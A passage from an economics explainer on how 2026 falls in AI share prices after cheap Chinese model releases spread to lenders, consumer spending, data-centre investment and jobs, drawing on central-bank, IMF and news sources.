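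Chip designers and data-centre operators fell most on 5 November, while Alphabet and Amazon each lost only 2.2%. This closely resembles January 2025, although no cheap model was involved that day. Large losses at chip companies are therefore a sign that investors expect less computing to be built, and a cheap model is just one possible reason. The K3 window looks different from both, because Alphabet lost almost three times as much as on 5 November, although the Nasdaq 100 lost only half as much. That makes it somewhat more likely that investors saw K3 as a threat to companies that sell models.

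Nvidia's shares then fell more over the five trading days to 11 November than they had in the DeepSeek crash, according to Ehsan's *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (2026). The fall coincided with a board investigation into the chief executive, Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China, and a high inflation figure. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November. On 20 November, after Reuters reported that the American securities regulator was looking into Nvidia's accounting, the shares fell another 14%, leaving them more than 47% below their October peak, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026). Nvidia had lost $1.16 trillion in market value in seven trading days, about twice what it lost on the day of the DeepSeek crash.

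Three days later the board reinstated Huang, and Nvidia's shares rose 31.5%. This added nearly $1 trillion, the largest one-day gain in market value on record, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The semiconductor index rose 14% and the data-centre company CoreWeave 22%, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Nvidia and Anthropic both fell sharply again the next day, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026).

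These swings show how nervous investors were about AI shares in general. For weeks they had grown more worried about the heavy borrowing behind data centres and about whether AI would ever earn enough to justify them. When investors are this unsure what a company is worth, fairly small news can move its price a lot. A cheap model released in such a month could well coincide with a much larger fall than if the same model were released in a calm one, and an event study would attribute the whole difference to the model.

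The S&P 500 lost 1.47% on 4 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), when news broke that Nvidia would probably be late with a quarterly filing and that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets. The fall was almost exactly as large as those in the R1 and K3 windows, though a late filing and a missed target are routine setbacks compared with the arrival of a new frontier competitor. For the American market as a whole, the falls around the two Chinese releases were of a size that occurs several times in most years.

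### The fall in Chinese AI shares

Chinese investors have lost money on AI as well. The STAR50, a Shanghai index full of AI and chip companies, fell steeply over the several months to late October 2026, and about $480 billion in market value was lost, according to a Reuters analysis cited in *Why China's AI bubble is bursting* (Schwartz, 2026). Reuters attributed the fall to high valuations, doubts about demand for AI and limits on Chinese exports.

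No foreign release set off this fall, but cheap models may still have contributed to it. The *Financial Times*, which Schwartz also cites, argued that Chinese laboratories had caused fierce price competition in both countries by giving models away, and that revenue might not cover the cost of building better models. Domestic competition can hurt investors in an AI laboratory as much as foreign competition, and Zhipu's shareholders had already lost a third of their money to another Chinese company in July.

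## How losses spread to other shares and to lenders

Many people who lose money when Nvidia's shares fall own them only through a pension or an index fund. Others have lent to a company whose income depends on the AI laboratories. How far a loss spreads and how much harm it does depend a great deal on how many of the people who lose money had borrowed.

### The weight of a few companies

The S&P 500 weights each company roughly by its share of the index's total market value. A company's direct effect on the index is that weight times the change in its share price. Nvidia's weight was about 7% in January 2025, so its 17% fall after R1 took 1.2 percentage points off the index. The whole index fell 1.5%, so the other companies fell only about 0.3% on average. In the K3 window, the index also fell 1.5% and Nvidia fell 4.6%. At a similar weight, Nvidia accounts for about 0.3 points of that fall,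 so most of it came from other companies.

Nvidia's weight in the index has changed quickly since then. Its shares jumped 31.5% on 23 November 2026, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value, which must have risen from a little over $3 trillion to a little over $4 trillion. If the index is worth about $60 trillion, Nvidia's weight rose from about 5% to 7% that day. If its weight were 6%, a repeat of its fall after R1 would lower the index by about 1%.

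The index would fall further if several large companies fell together. At the end of October, Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Tesla and Broadcom made up more than a third of it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026). If all eight fell 10%, the index would lose at least 3.3% even if every other share held its price. A cheap foreign model alone is unlikely to cause that, because the eight companies have different interests. Apple and Tesla earn little from selling AI, and Meta's shares rose on the day Nvidia's crashed.

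An ordinary index fund doesn't have to sell Nvidia when Nvidia falls, because the company's weight shrinks equally in the fund and in the index. The fund sells when savers withdraw money, and it then sells some of every share it holds. If savers withdraw $1 billion, the fund sells about $60 million of Nvidia and $940 million of other shares, including those of banks and retailers that would benefit from cheaper AI. Withdrawals prompted by a fall in AI shares can therefore lower the prices of those other shares too.

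### Stakes in the laboratories

Amazon's $53 billion gain on Anthropic, like the $9.5 billion pre-tax gain it had reported for the third quarter of 2025, was an increase in the recorded value of its stake, not cash. Suppose a cloud company owns 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth $150 billion at the offer price. If Anthropic's shares fell 20%, the company would report a $30 billion loss on the stake, even if its own business had an excellent quarter.

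While Anthropic was private, its owners revalued their stakes mainly when a new funding round set a price. Now that its shares trade, owners will generally have to value their stakes at the market price at the end of each quarter, so a rival's release could affect their reported profits within weeks.

Microsoft owns 26% of OpenAI, according to *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, which Myers West gave to a Senate committee in June 2026. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that stake is worth about $220 billion. Microsoft has accounted for it by recording its share of OpenAI's profits and losses, which cut Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. A fall in OpenAI's valuation would therefore not directly reduce Microsoft's profits unless Microsoft wrote down the stake. A price war would reduce them, because each extra $1 billion that OpenAI lost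 would cost Microsoft about $260 million. Microsoft also receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to an analyst interviewed by Morningstar, so it would lose that income too if price cuts reduced OpenAI's sales.

These stakes probably explain very little of how the owners' shares moved after K3. Alphabet held 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents. If it still held that much in July 2026, its stake was worth about $135 billion, based on the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's latest funding round. Futures on Anthropic fell 1.8% in the K3 window, which would have reduced the value of the stake by $2.4 billion. Alphabet's own shares fell 6.5%, a loss of nearly $200 billion even if the company had been worth only $3 trillion. If Anthropic had lost a third of its value, as Zhipu did, Alphabet would still have lost only $45 billion on the stake.

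### Suppliers that finance their customers

Chip designers and cloud companies also invest in or lend to the laboratories, which spend much of the money on those companies' products. Economists at the International Monetary Fund examined 14 of these "circular" deals made since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*).

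Suppose a chip designer invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends it all on the designer's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make, so the designer reports a gross profit of $7 billion and owns a $10 billion stake that really cost it only $3 billion. If the laboratory does well, the designer has made a good investment. If a rival's cheap model ruins the laboratory, the designer loses both the stake and next year's order. The lost order may be the larger loss, because shareholders who expected it to recur and valued the designer at 20 times its yearly profit would take $140 billion off its value.

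OpenAI is at the centre of several such arrangements. Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, lists OpenAI's promises to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave. Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. AMD agreed to a chip deal that could give OpenAI 10% of AMD. Myers West warns that if OpenAI's revenue falls short, the company will default on suppliers that also depend on one another. That is possible, but suppliers can renegotiate, and while computing is scarce they could sell some of the capacity to other customers.

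Chip designers have taken on a less visible risk by guaranteeing the future value of used chips. Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a summary of the Federal Reserve's latest financial stability report, explains that these guarantees help AI companies borrow against the chips they buy. If a designer guarantees that a chip will be worth $10,000 in three years and the market price is then $4,000, the designer owes $6,000. A model that needs far less computing could lower the price of used chips and cut orders for new ones at the same time, so the designer would have to pay out on its guarantees while its income was falling. K3 was much less of a danger in this respect than R1 because it added to demand for chips.

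### Investors who borrowed to buy shares

An investor with $50,000 borrows another $50,000 and buys $100,000 of shares. The shares fall 30%, to $70,000. The investor still owes $50,000, so only $20,000 of the holding, or 29%, is now the investor's own money. A broker who requires 40% will issue a margin call, a demand for more cash. An investor without spare cash has to sell $20,000 of shares to repay part of the loan. Those sales push the price down further, which can trigger margin calls for other investors. Someone who bought the same shares without borrowing has also seen them fall 30%, but doesn't have to sell.

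Some funds do the borrowing for their investors. A fund that promises three times an index's daily return holds $300 million of exposure for every $100 million its investors put in. On 5 November 2026, when the main semiconductor index fell 12%, a fund tracking it this way would have lost $36 million of the $100 million. With $64 million left, it should have had $192 million of exposure but would still have had $264 million, so it would have had to sell $72 million in a falling market. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, the investor Rebecca Patterson points out that forced selling of this kind usually ends within days or weeks. It makes a crash deeper but isn't by itself a reason to expect companies to earn less.

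Borrowing to buy shares has increased substantially since December 2025, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). Hedge funds' borrowing in the United States is at its highest since the data began in 2013, according to Yicai, although they use it for many trades unrelated to AI.

### South Korea in the summer of 2026

South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, fell 28%, from 9,385.6 on 19 June 2026 to 6,755.75 on 27 July. The Chinese opinion article *30年前的危险时刻再次出现，但这次美联储别无选择* (金, 2026) reports that nearly a tenth of small investors faced margin calls or forced sales, but gives no source for that figure. It also reports that funds using borrowed money lost far more than the index.

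The Korean market depends heavily on two memory-chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix. If they made up 40% of the index and each fell 35%, they would have directly taken 14 percentage points off it, half of its total fall. Memory-chip shares in the United States also fell by 30–40% at their worst, but the main American indices hardly moved because these shares are a small part of them.

K3 can't have started the Korean fall, because Moonshot released it almost four weeks after the peak. The KOSPI began the year at about 4,200 and more than doubled in under six months, so many investors had large gains to protect. At the end of July it was still about 60% above its level at the start of the year. Investors around the world were already selling chip shares, and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran threatened South Korea, which imports nearly all its oil.

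金 also points to doubts about whether companies such as Google, whose cash flow had just turned negative, could keep spending so much on data centres. Korean chipmakers' profits depend on that spending. The article argues that Chinese open models could gradually take away American laboratories' power to set prices, after which investors would reassess trillions of dollars of AI investment. K3 may well have deepened the last part of the fall for this reason, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the margin calls.

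### Lenders to data centres

Until recently, the largest cloud companies paid for most of their data centres out of their own cash, but that is changing because the bills have become so large. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI data centres will need $5.2 trillion of investment by 2030. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank expected about half of the money for AI infrastructure to come from outside the big technology companies, most of it as debt.

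In a typical arrangement, a developer sets up a separate company to own one data centre. The new company borrows to build it and repays the loan from the rent, which a large technology company has promised to pay for years. Suppose the building and its equipment cost $100 million. The developer puts in $20 million, investors who accept more risk for a higher return lend $20 million, and cautious lenders provide $60 million on condition that they are repaid first. If the tenant goes bankrupt and the data centre sells for $70 million, the developer loses everything, the riskier lenders lose half their money and the cautious lenders lose nothing.

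The risk to lenders therefore depends more on who rents the data centre than on the price of tokens. Amazon would keep paying rent on a half-empty data centre, so its shareholders would bear the loss. An AI laboratory or a small cloud company with few other customers might be unable to pay, and lenders could then lose money.

The Federal Reserve examined these debts closely for the first time in November 2026. Most of the figures below come from Lichtenberg (2026), *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

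| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| The seven companies' own debt, expected by the end of 2026 | Over $800 billion |
| Leases they have signed that have not yet started | Over $1 trillion |
| Their guarantees and contracts to pay whether or not they use the service | Over $2 trillion |
| AI-related debt issued in 2026, up to October | Over $680 billion |
| AI-related public debt outstanding | Over $1.1 trillion |
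| Exposure of the largest American banks | Close to $1 trillion |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some debts twice. The leases and contracts are spread over many years, and the companies will get computing or buildings in return. The Bank of England puts large technology companies' financial exposure to AI at over $4 trillion, according to 格隆汇's *英国央行：人工智能领域4万亿美元的风险敞口正加剧市场风险* (2026).

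Official estimates of AI's share of the bond market depend on which companies they count. The Federal Reserve puts it at about 31% of this year's borrowing by financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Bank of England's figure is about 8%, or $305 billion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That figure covers only bonds from the biggest cloud companies and leaves out chipmakers and data-centre operators.

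High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier part of the data-centre debt, according to Lichtenberg. The banks' exposure of nearly $1 trillion is probably safer than its size suggests, because it includes loans to electricity companies and some of the world's richest companies. A 5% loss would be about $50 billion, or about a third of what the six largest American banks earned in 2024. Banks also lend to the private lending funds, so they could lose money on data centres they did not finance directly.

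### Why debt makes a crash worse

The S&P 500 fell by about half between 2000 and 2002, when the internet boom ended, and by 57% between 2007 and 2009. American output fell only about 0.3% in the first episode but about 4% in the second. Most people who lost money on internet shares had bought them with their own savings, and their losses did not cause anyone else to fail. In 2007 house prices were falling. Families had borrowed to buy their homes, and the banks that held their mortgages had themselves borrowed nearly all the money they lent.

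A bank with $100 of loans might have $5 of its own capital and $95 of other people's money. If it loses $1, it has $4 of capital left. To get its capital back to 5% of its loans, it must either raise new money from shareholders or shrink its loans to $80. A $1 loss can therefore remove almost $20 of lending, much of it to businesses that had nothing to do with the original mistake. Besides debt, another difference between the two crashes was that far more families owned houses than internet shares.

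The first crash involved one heavily indebted industry. Telephone and internet companies had borrowed to lay far more cable than customers needed, and WorldCom's failure in 2002 was the largest American bankruptcy up to then. Bondholders lost a lot of money, but the banking system held up. Data centres resemble those cable networks in several ways, and the Federal Reserve expects investment in them may soon grow faster than telecom investment did in the 1990s, according to Yicai. The biggest data centre owners are much more profitable than WorldCom was, which makes a similar wave of bankruptcies less likely.

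### What the central banks and the IMF expect

Bankers and investors named AI more often than any other danger to the financial system in the Federal Reserve's autumn survey. Of the 23 surveyed, 87% named it, up from 50% in the spring. Some were worried about share prices and others about AI-driven cyberattacks. The Federal Reserve still considers American banks sound. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, said on 16 November that the staff had begun to model AI scenarios, from a growth boom to a disappointment. Michael Barr, one of its governors, warned that complicated financing could make a sell-off worse "as it is hard to know where risk resides".

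In the IMF's main scenario for AI, disappointing investment and profits lower share prices, and circular deals and debt deepen the fall. A fall in AI shares would not necessarily threaten the financial system unless it led lenders to cut credit, according to 耿 and 刘 (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*. In an IMF test of a severe shock, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The test isn't specific to AI, so it doesn't estimate what a cheap model would cost banks. Vamvakidis and Wu add that governments have less room to help than in earlier crises because of high debts and rising inflation.

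The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November during a turbulent month for AI shares, describes repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn, but only limited spillovers between markets. It also warns that AI financing is tying markets more closely together. The autumn's losses fell mainly on shareholders. Computing was still scarce and AI companies had strong reason to keep paying for it, so lenders don't yet know how much a data centre is worth once its tenant no longer needs it.

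## How falling share prices affect spending, investment and jobs

Shareholders who never borrowed a cent can still weaken the economy when share prices fall, because they feel poorer and spend less. Economists call this the wealth effect. A simple formula gives its rough size:

fall in yearly spending = lost wealth × yearly spending per dollar of wealth

American shares lost about $3 trillion in the first week of November 2026. If people spend 2.7 cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose, a lasting loss of that size would lower spending by $81 billion a year. That is about 0.25% of GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year, which is about $33 trillion. The economist Menzie Chinn made almost the same calculation in Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) and judged the effect small by itself, given that Americans consume about $22.5 trillion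 a year.

By the formula, the roughly $1 trillion that the market lost after R1 would cut spending by $27 billion, less than 0.1% of GDP, and even that assumes the loss was permanent and fell entirely on American households. Nvidia soon recovered most of its loss, so R1 probably had no noticeable effect on what Americans spent.

### How economists measure the rate

It is hard to measure how many cents shareholders cut from their spending for each dollar they lose, because share prices respond to expected events. If investors foresee a recession, shares fall first and spending falls later, even if no shareholder cut back because of the loss. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) addresses this problem by comparing American counties. When the market rises, people in counties with many shareholders gain more than people in counties with few, though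 all the counties belong to the same national economy.

The researchers estimated each county's share wealth from the dividends on residents' tax returns, added an estimate for retirement accounts, and used the market's return to calculate how much residents had gained or lost. They then looked at how local jobs and pay changed. By their estimates, if a county's workers earn $1 billion a year and its residents gain $10 million on their shares, total pay in the county would be about $218,000 a year higher seven quarters later.

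The extra jobs were in home building and in businesses that serve local people, such as shops and restaurants. Factories and other businesses that sell to the whole country didn't hire more. This is good evidence that local spending created the jobs. If rich counties had done better for some other reason whenever shares rose, their factories should have grown too.

Finally, Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors converted pay into spending. They allowed for the part of a business's income that goes to workers, and for the further local spending when those workers spend their wages. They estimated that spending changes by 3.2 cents a year per dollar of share wealth. Both adjustments use values from earlier research, so the exact number is less certain than the finding that jobs respond.

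The Banque de France article *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026) uses national data from 1990 to 2019. Its equation relates consumption to income, government benefits, credit, unemployment and wealth, and separates the wealth of the top fifth of households by income from everyone else's. According to Chinn, the results are based on a rate of about 2.7 cents. National data can't fully separate the effect of lost wealth from the effect of the bad news behind it, so it is reassuring that the county comparison gives a similar number.

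Other estimates are close to these. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, from EPI, a left-leaning American think tank, uses 2 cents per dollar. Chinn cites Federal Reserve research that put the rate at 3.4 cents in 2000 and 2.6 cents in 2019. At rates of 2 to 3.4 cents, a $3 trillion loss would cut spending by $60–102 billion a year, at most about 0.3% of GDP.

The formula gives a one-time drop in the level of spending, after which spending can grow again. But consumption growth can also slow if share prices just stop rising. Bigot and Espic estimate that growing wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1% rise in consumption in 2025. Without it, consumption would have grown about one percentage point less, a difference worth about 0.7% of GDP. The French statistics office, INSEE (2026), put the wealth effect much lower, at 0.1 percentage points of American growth in 2025,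 perhaps because it was looking at gains linked to AI.

### If the market fell by a quarter or a half

In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026), Mitra and Rapach, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, examine three much larger losses, in which the S&P 500 falls by 25%, 35% or 50%. The index has fallen by more than 25% five times since the mid-twentieth century. The economists project drops in consumption that are large by historical standards and big enough to matter for the business cycle.

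The table below gives rough estimates from the simple formula, not the Atlanta projection. It uses EPI's figure of $40 trillion for the shares households own and a rate of 2.7 cents per dollar, and it assumes that all shares fall as much as the index.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Lost wealth | Fall in yearly spending | Share of consumption | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10 trillion | $270 billion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
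| 35% | $14 trillion | $378 billion | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 50% | $20 trillion | $540 billion | 2.4% | 1.6% |

Consumption grew by 2.5% in the year to September 2026. A 50% fall would wipe out nearly all growth of that size if the whole effect arrived within a year, but people adjust their spending over a year or two. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% around each of the two Chinese releases, so a new model would have to cause a fall about 17 times as large to reach even the mildest of the three cases.

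Mitra and Rapach also find that consumption responds more strongly to the stock market than it used to, even though the rate fell from 3.4 to 2.6 cents. Both can be true if households own far more shares relative to their spending. For example, if share wealth doubled relative to spending while the rate fell by a quarter, a 10% fall in the market would reduce spending by one and a half times as much as before.

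### Who owns the shares

The richest 1% of American households own more than half of the shares and funds that individuals hold, according to *AI若暴雷美国经济真伤不起？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. A couple about to retire with $400,000 may well cancel a holiday after losing $40,000, while a couple with $20 million may not change how they live at all after losing $2 million. When more of the losses fall on very rich people, spending therefore falls by fewer cents for each dollar lost. The Federal Reserve research that Chinn cites attributes the decline in that rate to this concentration of ownership.

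But rich households also do much of the country's spending. Marketplace, a public radio programme, reported in 2025 that the top tenth of earners account for nearly half of American retail spending. An analyst quoted in Fortune (2025) warned that the economy increasingly relies on what high earners choose to spend, which in turn relies on share prices staying high. Chinn estimates that shares now make up about 31% of household net worth, up from 26% in 2000. 财联社 puts the current figure at 35%.

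The people who lose their jobs after a market fall often own few shares. When wealthy customers eat out less and put off new kitchens, waiters lose shifts and carpenters lose work. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in share prices would raise total pay by at least 1.7% and hours worked by at least 0.7% after two years, if the central bank did not respond. If a 20% fall had an equal and opposite effect, a country with about 160 million jobs would lose hours equivalent to over a million of them.

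Falling share prices affect spending less in countries where households own fewer shares. Shares made up nearly 40% of gross household wealth in the United States in 2025 but only 15% in France, where many of them are stakes in people's own unlisted businesses. A French family is therefore much less likely than an American one to cut its spending when Nvidia's shares fall.

### How lower share prices slow data-centre building

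Falling share prices can also reduce capital expenditure, companies' spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. A young cloud company that wants to raise $1 billion by selling new shares has to sell 10 million at $100 each, or 20 million at $50. At the lower price, its existing owners give up more of the company to pay for the same data centre, and they may decide the data centre isn't worth building.

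A company with plenty of cash doesn't have to sell shares to fund a project, but it still has to expect a decent return. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and should bring in $2.5 billion a year, after running costs, for five years. If the company wants a return of 7%, that income is worth $10.25 billion today, so the project is just worth building. If a rival's cheap model lowers the expected income by 10%, the income is worth only $9.2 billion and the company should cancel. Share prices would fall on the same news, but the company would cancel because of the lower expected income, whatever happened to its share price.

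Companies outside AI may invest less too. Jeffrey Korzenik, chief economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, said in Marketplace's *How a falling stock market could dent consumer spending* (2026) that a manufacturer who feels bad about the economy's future will hesitate to buy robots. He thought only a serious fall in the market would have a big impact.

These decisions affect very large sums. Americans are spending about $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). A research paper discussed in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects $10.3 trillion of such spending from 2025 to 2032.

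In *美国AI牛市丧钟响起？* (2026), a column in the business daily Yicai, the economist 陶冬 expects companies to finish most of the data centres they have started, while projects that still need money and a grid connection face long delays. He therefore expects most of the damage to the wider economy to come in 2028 or later.

### Why imports soften the blow

GDP counts only what a country produces at home. When an American company buys $100 million of servers made in Taiwan, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $100 million for imports, so neither buying the servers nor canceling the order changes American GDP.

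Chinn makes this point in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) and adds that the full effect depends on multipliers, the further rounds of spending that each dollar sets off. If the multipliers for investment and imports are about equal, the end of the AI investment boom would leave GDP almost unchanged, but the fall in share prices would still reduce consumption.

Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated the effects of the rise in data-centre spending using the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model, which has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and finance. He compared the actual economy with a simulated one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending exceeded that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three quarters of the extra equipment and building work came from abroad.

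The data-centre building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. When Furman included the rise in share prices that came with it, the total effect was a 0.6% increase in GDP and a 0.3-point fall in unemployment. Shareholders' extra spending therefore raised GDP about as much as building the data centres did.

These estimates leave out any productivity gains from AI. They also assume that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates when demand grows, which holds back housing and other activity. Without those rate increases, the boom would have added more. Furman describes the estimates as the result of one model, not "the definitive truth".

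Some well-known claims about AI's contribution are much larger. An article on the brokerage site Longport reported in November 2025 that AI investment might have supplied nearly half of American growth in the first half of that year. One can get such a number from EPI's figures by counting everything that computers, software, research and data centres added to growth in those months, which was about 0.76 percentage points. But they had added 0.4 points in an average year before the boom, so only the difference of about 0.35 points is plausibly due to AI, and some of the spending behind it went on imported equipment.

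Much of the loss from cancelled orders would fall on the countries that make the equipment. Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at the consultancy Capital Economics, expects slower AI investment to reduce growth in 2027 by about 3 percentage points in Taiwan, 1 point in South Korea and 0.3 points in the United States (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*).

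### A slowdown or a recession

Furman's model works about equally well in reverse. If the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. He says this would be nothing like a recession, which is a broad fall in output and employment lasting more than a few months.

Redwood also expects a mild slowdown, although she thinks the S&P 500 will end 2027 about 17% below its October 2026 peak and AI investment will fall by about 10% in 2028. She calculates that AI companies would need ten times their current revenue from outside customers by 2030 to justify their planned spending. But the big cloud companies will have to keep replacing old equipment, and she expects AI to raise American productivity by about 1% a year as more businesses use it. She also notes that a fall in capital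 expenditure has not usually caused a recession by itself.

The columnist Robert Kuttner is much more pessimistic. In *The Coming AI Meltdown* (2026), he argues that AI investment has artificially held up share prices, output and jobs, and that the unwinding could be catastrophic. Deutsche Bank went nearly as far a year earlier, saying that AI spending was keeping the United States out of recession (Fortune, 2025). The growth figures don't support this. American GDP grew by 2.2% over 2025, and Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) attributes only 0.4 percentage points of that to AI investment. The economy would still have grown without AI investment, even after also subtracting a generous estimate of the wealth effect.

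EPI's analysis falls in between. The wealth effect and the investment effect, both rounded up, total nearly 1% of GDP. An economy growing at 2.5% could absorb that, but an already weak one might not, and EPI found that business investment outside AI was shrinking.

陶冬 describes a stress case in which delays to data centres also bring down share prices and consumption. American growth is 1.2% instead of 2.5% in 2027 and 0.8% instead of 2.6% in 2028, and unemployment rises above 5%. This is not a recession, but 陶冬 thinks the outcome could be worse if shares fell further or it became hard to trade and borrow. According to Longport's article, a 20–30% fall in shares could take 1–1.5 percentage points off growth and start a recession. A 25% fall would reduce GDP by only about 0.8% through the wealth effect, so a loss of 1–1.5 points would also require lower investment or tighter credit.

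Barro and Ursúa studied stock market crashes in 25 countries, counting any fall of 25% or more after inflation. In 30% of cases, the country also had a depression, in which output or consumption fell by at least 10%. In 11% of cases, output or consumption fell by at least 25%. Ordinary recessions are much milder than these depressions, so the 30% figure understates how often crashes and recessions occur together. It is also weak evidence of how often crashes cause depressions, because investors sell shares when they expect a war or a banking crisis, which could itself cause one.

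Most of the disagreement is about whether the losses stay with shareholders. If share prices fall about as much as they did around R1 and K3, the forecasters who expect a mild slowdown are almost certainly right. A recession becomes much more plausible if the fall is many times larger and lenders also cut credit to healthy businesses. Furman, who doubts that a crisis like 2008 is coming, says in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026) that any big hidden problem would most likely be in the financial system, which his model is badly suited to capture.

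### What interest-rate cuts and public spending can offset

When a central bank cuts interest rates, mortgages, car loans and business loans get cheaper. Families with mortgages may be able to refinance and spend what they save. The county study's jobs estimate assumes none of this happens, so the loss of work after a 20% fall in shares would probably be smaller than estimated.

Rate cuts could also revive businesses that the AI boom has squeezed. Furman reports that American private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending fell 22% on new factories and 13% on new offices, after adjusting for construction costs. High interest rates are only part of the reason. But if demand from AI companies faded, the Federal Reserve could lower rates, and some builders and electricians could go back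 to other projects.

The Federal Reserve had less freedom to do this in late 2026 because inflation was above its target. In November, investors worried that it would raise rates at its December meeting. A fall in share prices might only persuade it to leave rates unchanged, which would help, but less than a large cut. Lower rates also take many months to fully affect spending.

Lower rates also cannot bring back profits that a rival has taken. Suppose a company expects constant yearly profits forever, and investors discount them at 10%. A rival then halves the profits. Even if rate cuts lowered investors' discount rate to 9%, the company would still be worth 44% less than before. The central bank can help a laid-off waiter find work without restoring the shareholder's fortune, and its job includes supporting full employment but not high share prices. The analyst in Fortune's report nevertheless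 thought that the economy's dependence on shares gives the Federal Reserve and Congress more reason to support the market.

Governments can replace lost demand more directly by giving money to people who will spend it. EPI recommends higher unemployment benefits, food aid and tax credits for families with children. The $81 billion in demand lost from a $3 trillion market fall equals about $600 per American household. Congress could afford to replace it, though doing so would add to a debt that already worries the IMF.

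Some of this help is automatic, because a government pays more in benefits and collects less in tax when people lose their jobs. EPI considers these automatic stabilizers weak in the United States and expects recent cuts to food aid and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to weaken them further. Any further help needs a new law, and from January 2027 a Democratic Congress and a Republican president would have to agree on it. A late or small response can do a lot of harm. EPI blames the slow recovery after 2008 mainly on governments that cut spending too soon, and much less on the banking crisis.

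### When a cheap rival causes the bust

Most of these forecasts concern a general AI bust, in which the technology earns less than investors hoped. In one of the Federal Reserve's three AI scenarios, AI disappoints, share prices fall, growth slows and unemployment rises, according to 观察者网's *美联储主席警告* (2026). Even after recovering, the economy in this scenario may never get the productivity gains people expected. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, stressed that the scenarios are not forecasts.

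A cheap rival can lower AI companies' share prices as much as a failure of the technology would, even though AI still works as well as before. As EPI puts it, "AI could be a huge productivity boost and yet fail to generate profits!" Shareholders cut their spending in both cases, but when the cause is a cheap rival, other businesses also pay less for AI, which leaves them more money for wages, investment or lower prices.

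Share prices fall within days, but customers receive those savings only gradually, as they buy. A 20% price cut by Anthropic would save its customers about $14 billion a year, based on its sales in autumn 2026, while a $3 trillion stock market loss would reduce consumer spending by $81 billion. A large enough fall in share prices could therefore weaken the economy in the first year or two, even if cheaper AI eventually made the country richer.

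The early benefit is also small because many businesses still use AI very little. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that most companies used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on productivity and jobs were small until about mid-2026. Companies that don't pay for AI save nothing when its price falls, though a low enough price may persuade them to start.

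Data-centre building would probably fall less than in a general bust, unless the rival's method needed far fewer chips. R1 seemed to use such a method, but Furman's data show that American spending on data centres, which began to rise above its trend in mid-2024, was still climbing more than a year and a half after R1's release. K3 gave companies even less reason to cancel projects.

If cheap AI works well, it could put some people out of work. In another of the Federal Reserve's scenarios, AI speeds up growth but replaces so many workers that unemployment rises, and a lower price would make replacing workers attractive to more employers. EPI is not very worried about this, because when productivity grows quickly in one industry, employment tends to fall there and rise elsewhere. But employment elsewhere would rise only if people spent the extra income. If most of it went to people who saved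 it, lower interest rates and more public spending would again be the obvious remedies.

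## Why a loss to shareholders is not an equal loss to the country

When a rival forces a company to cut its prices, the company's shares fall because they are a claim on future profit, but its customers keep the extra money they would have paid. If the shareholders and customers are in the same country, that country can lose $500 billion of market value without becoming $500 billion poorer.

### What GDP leaves out

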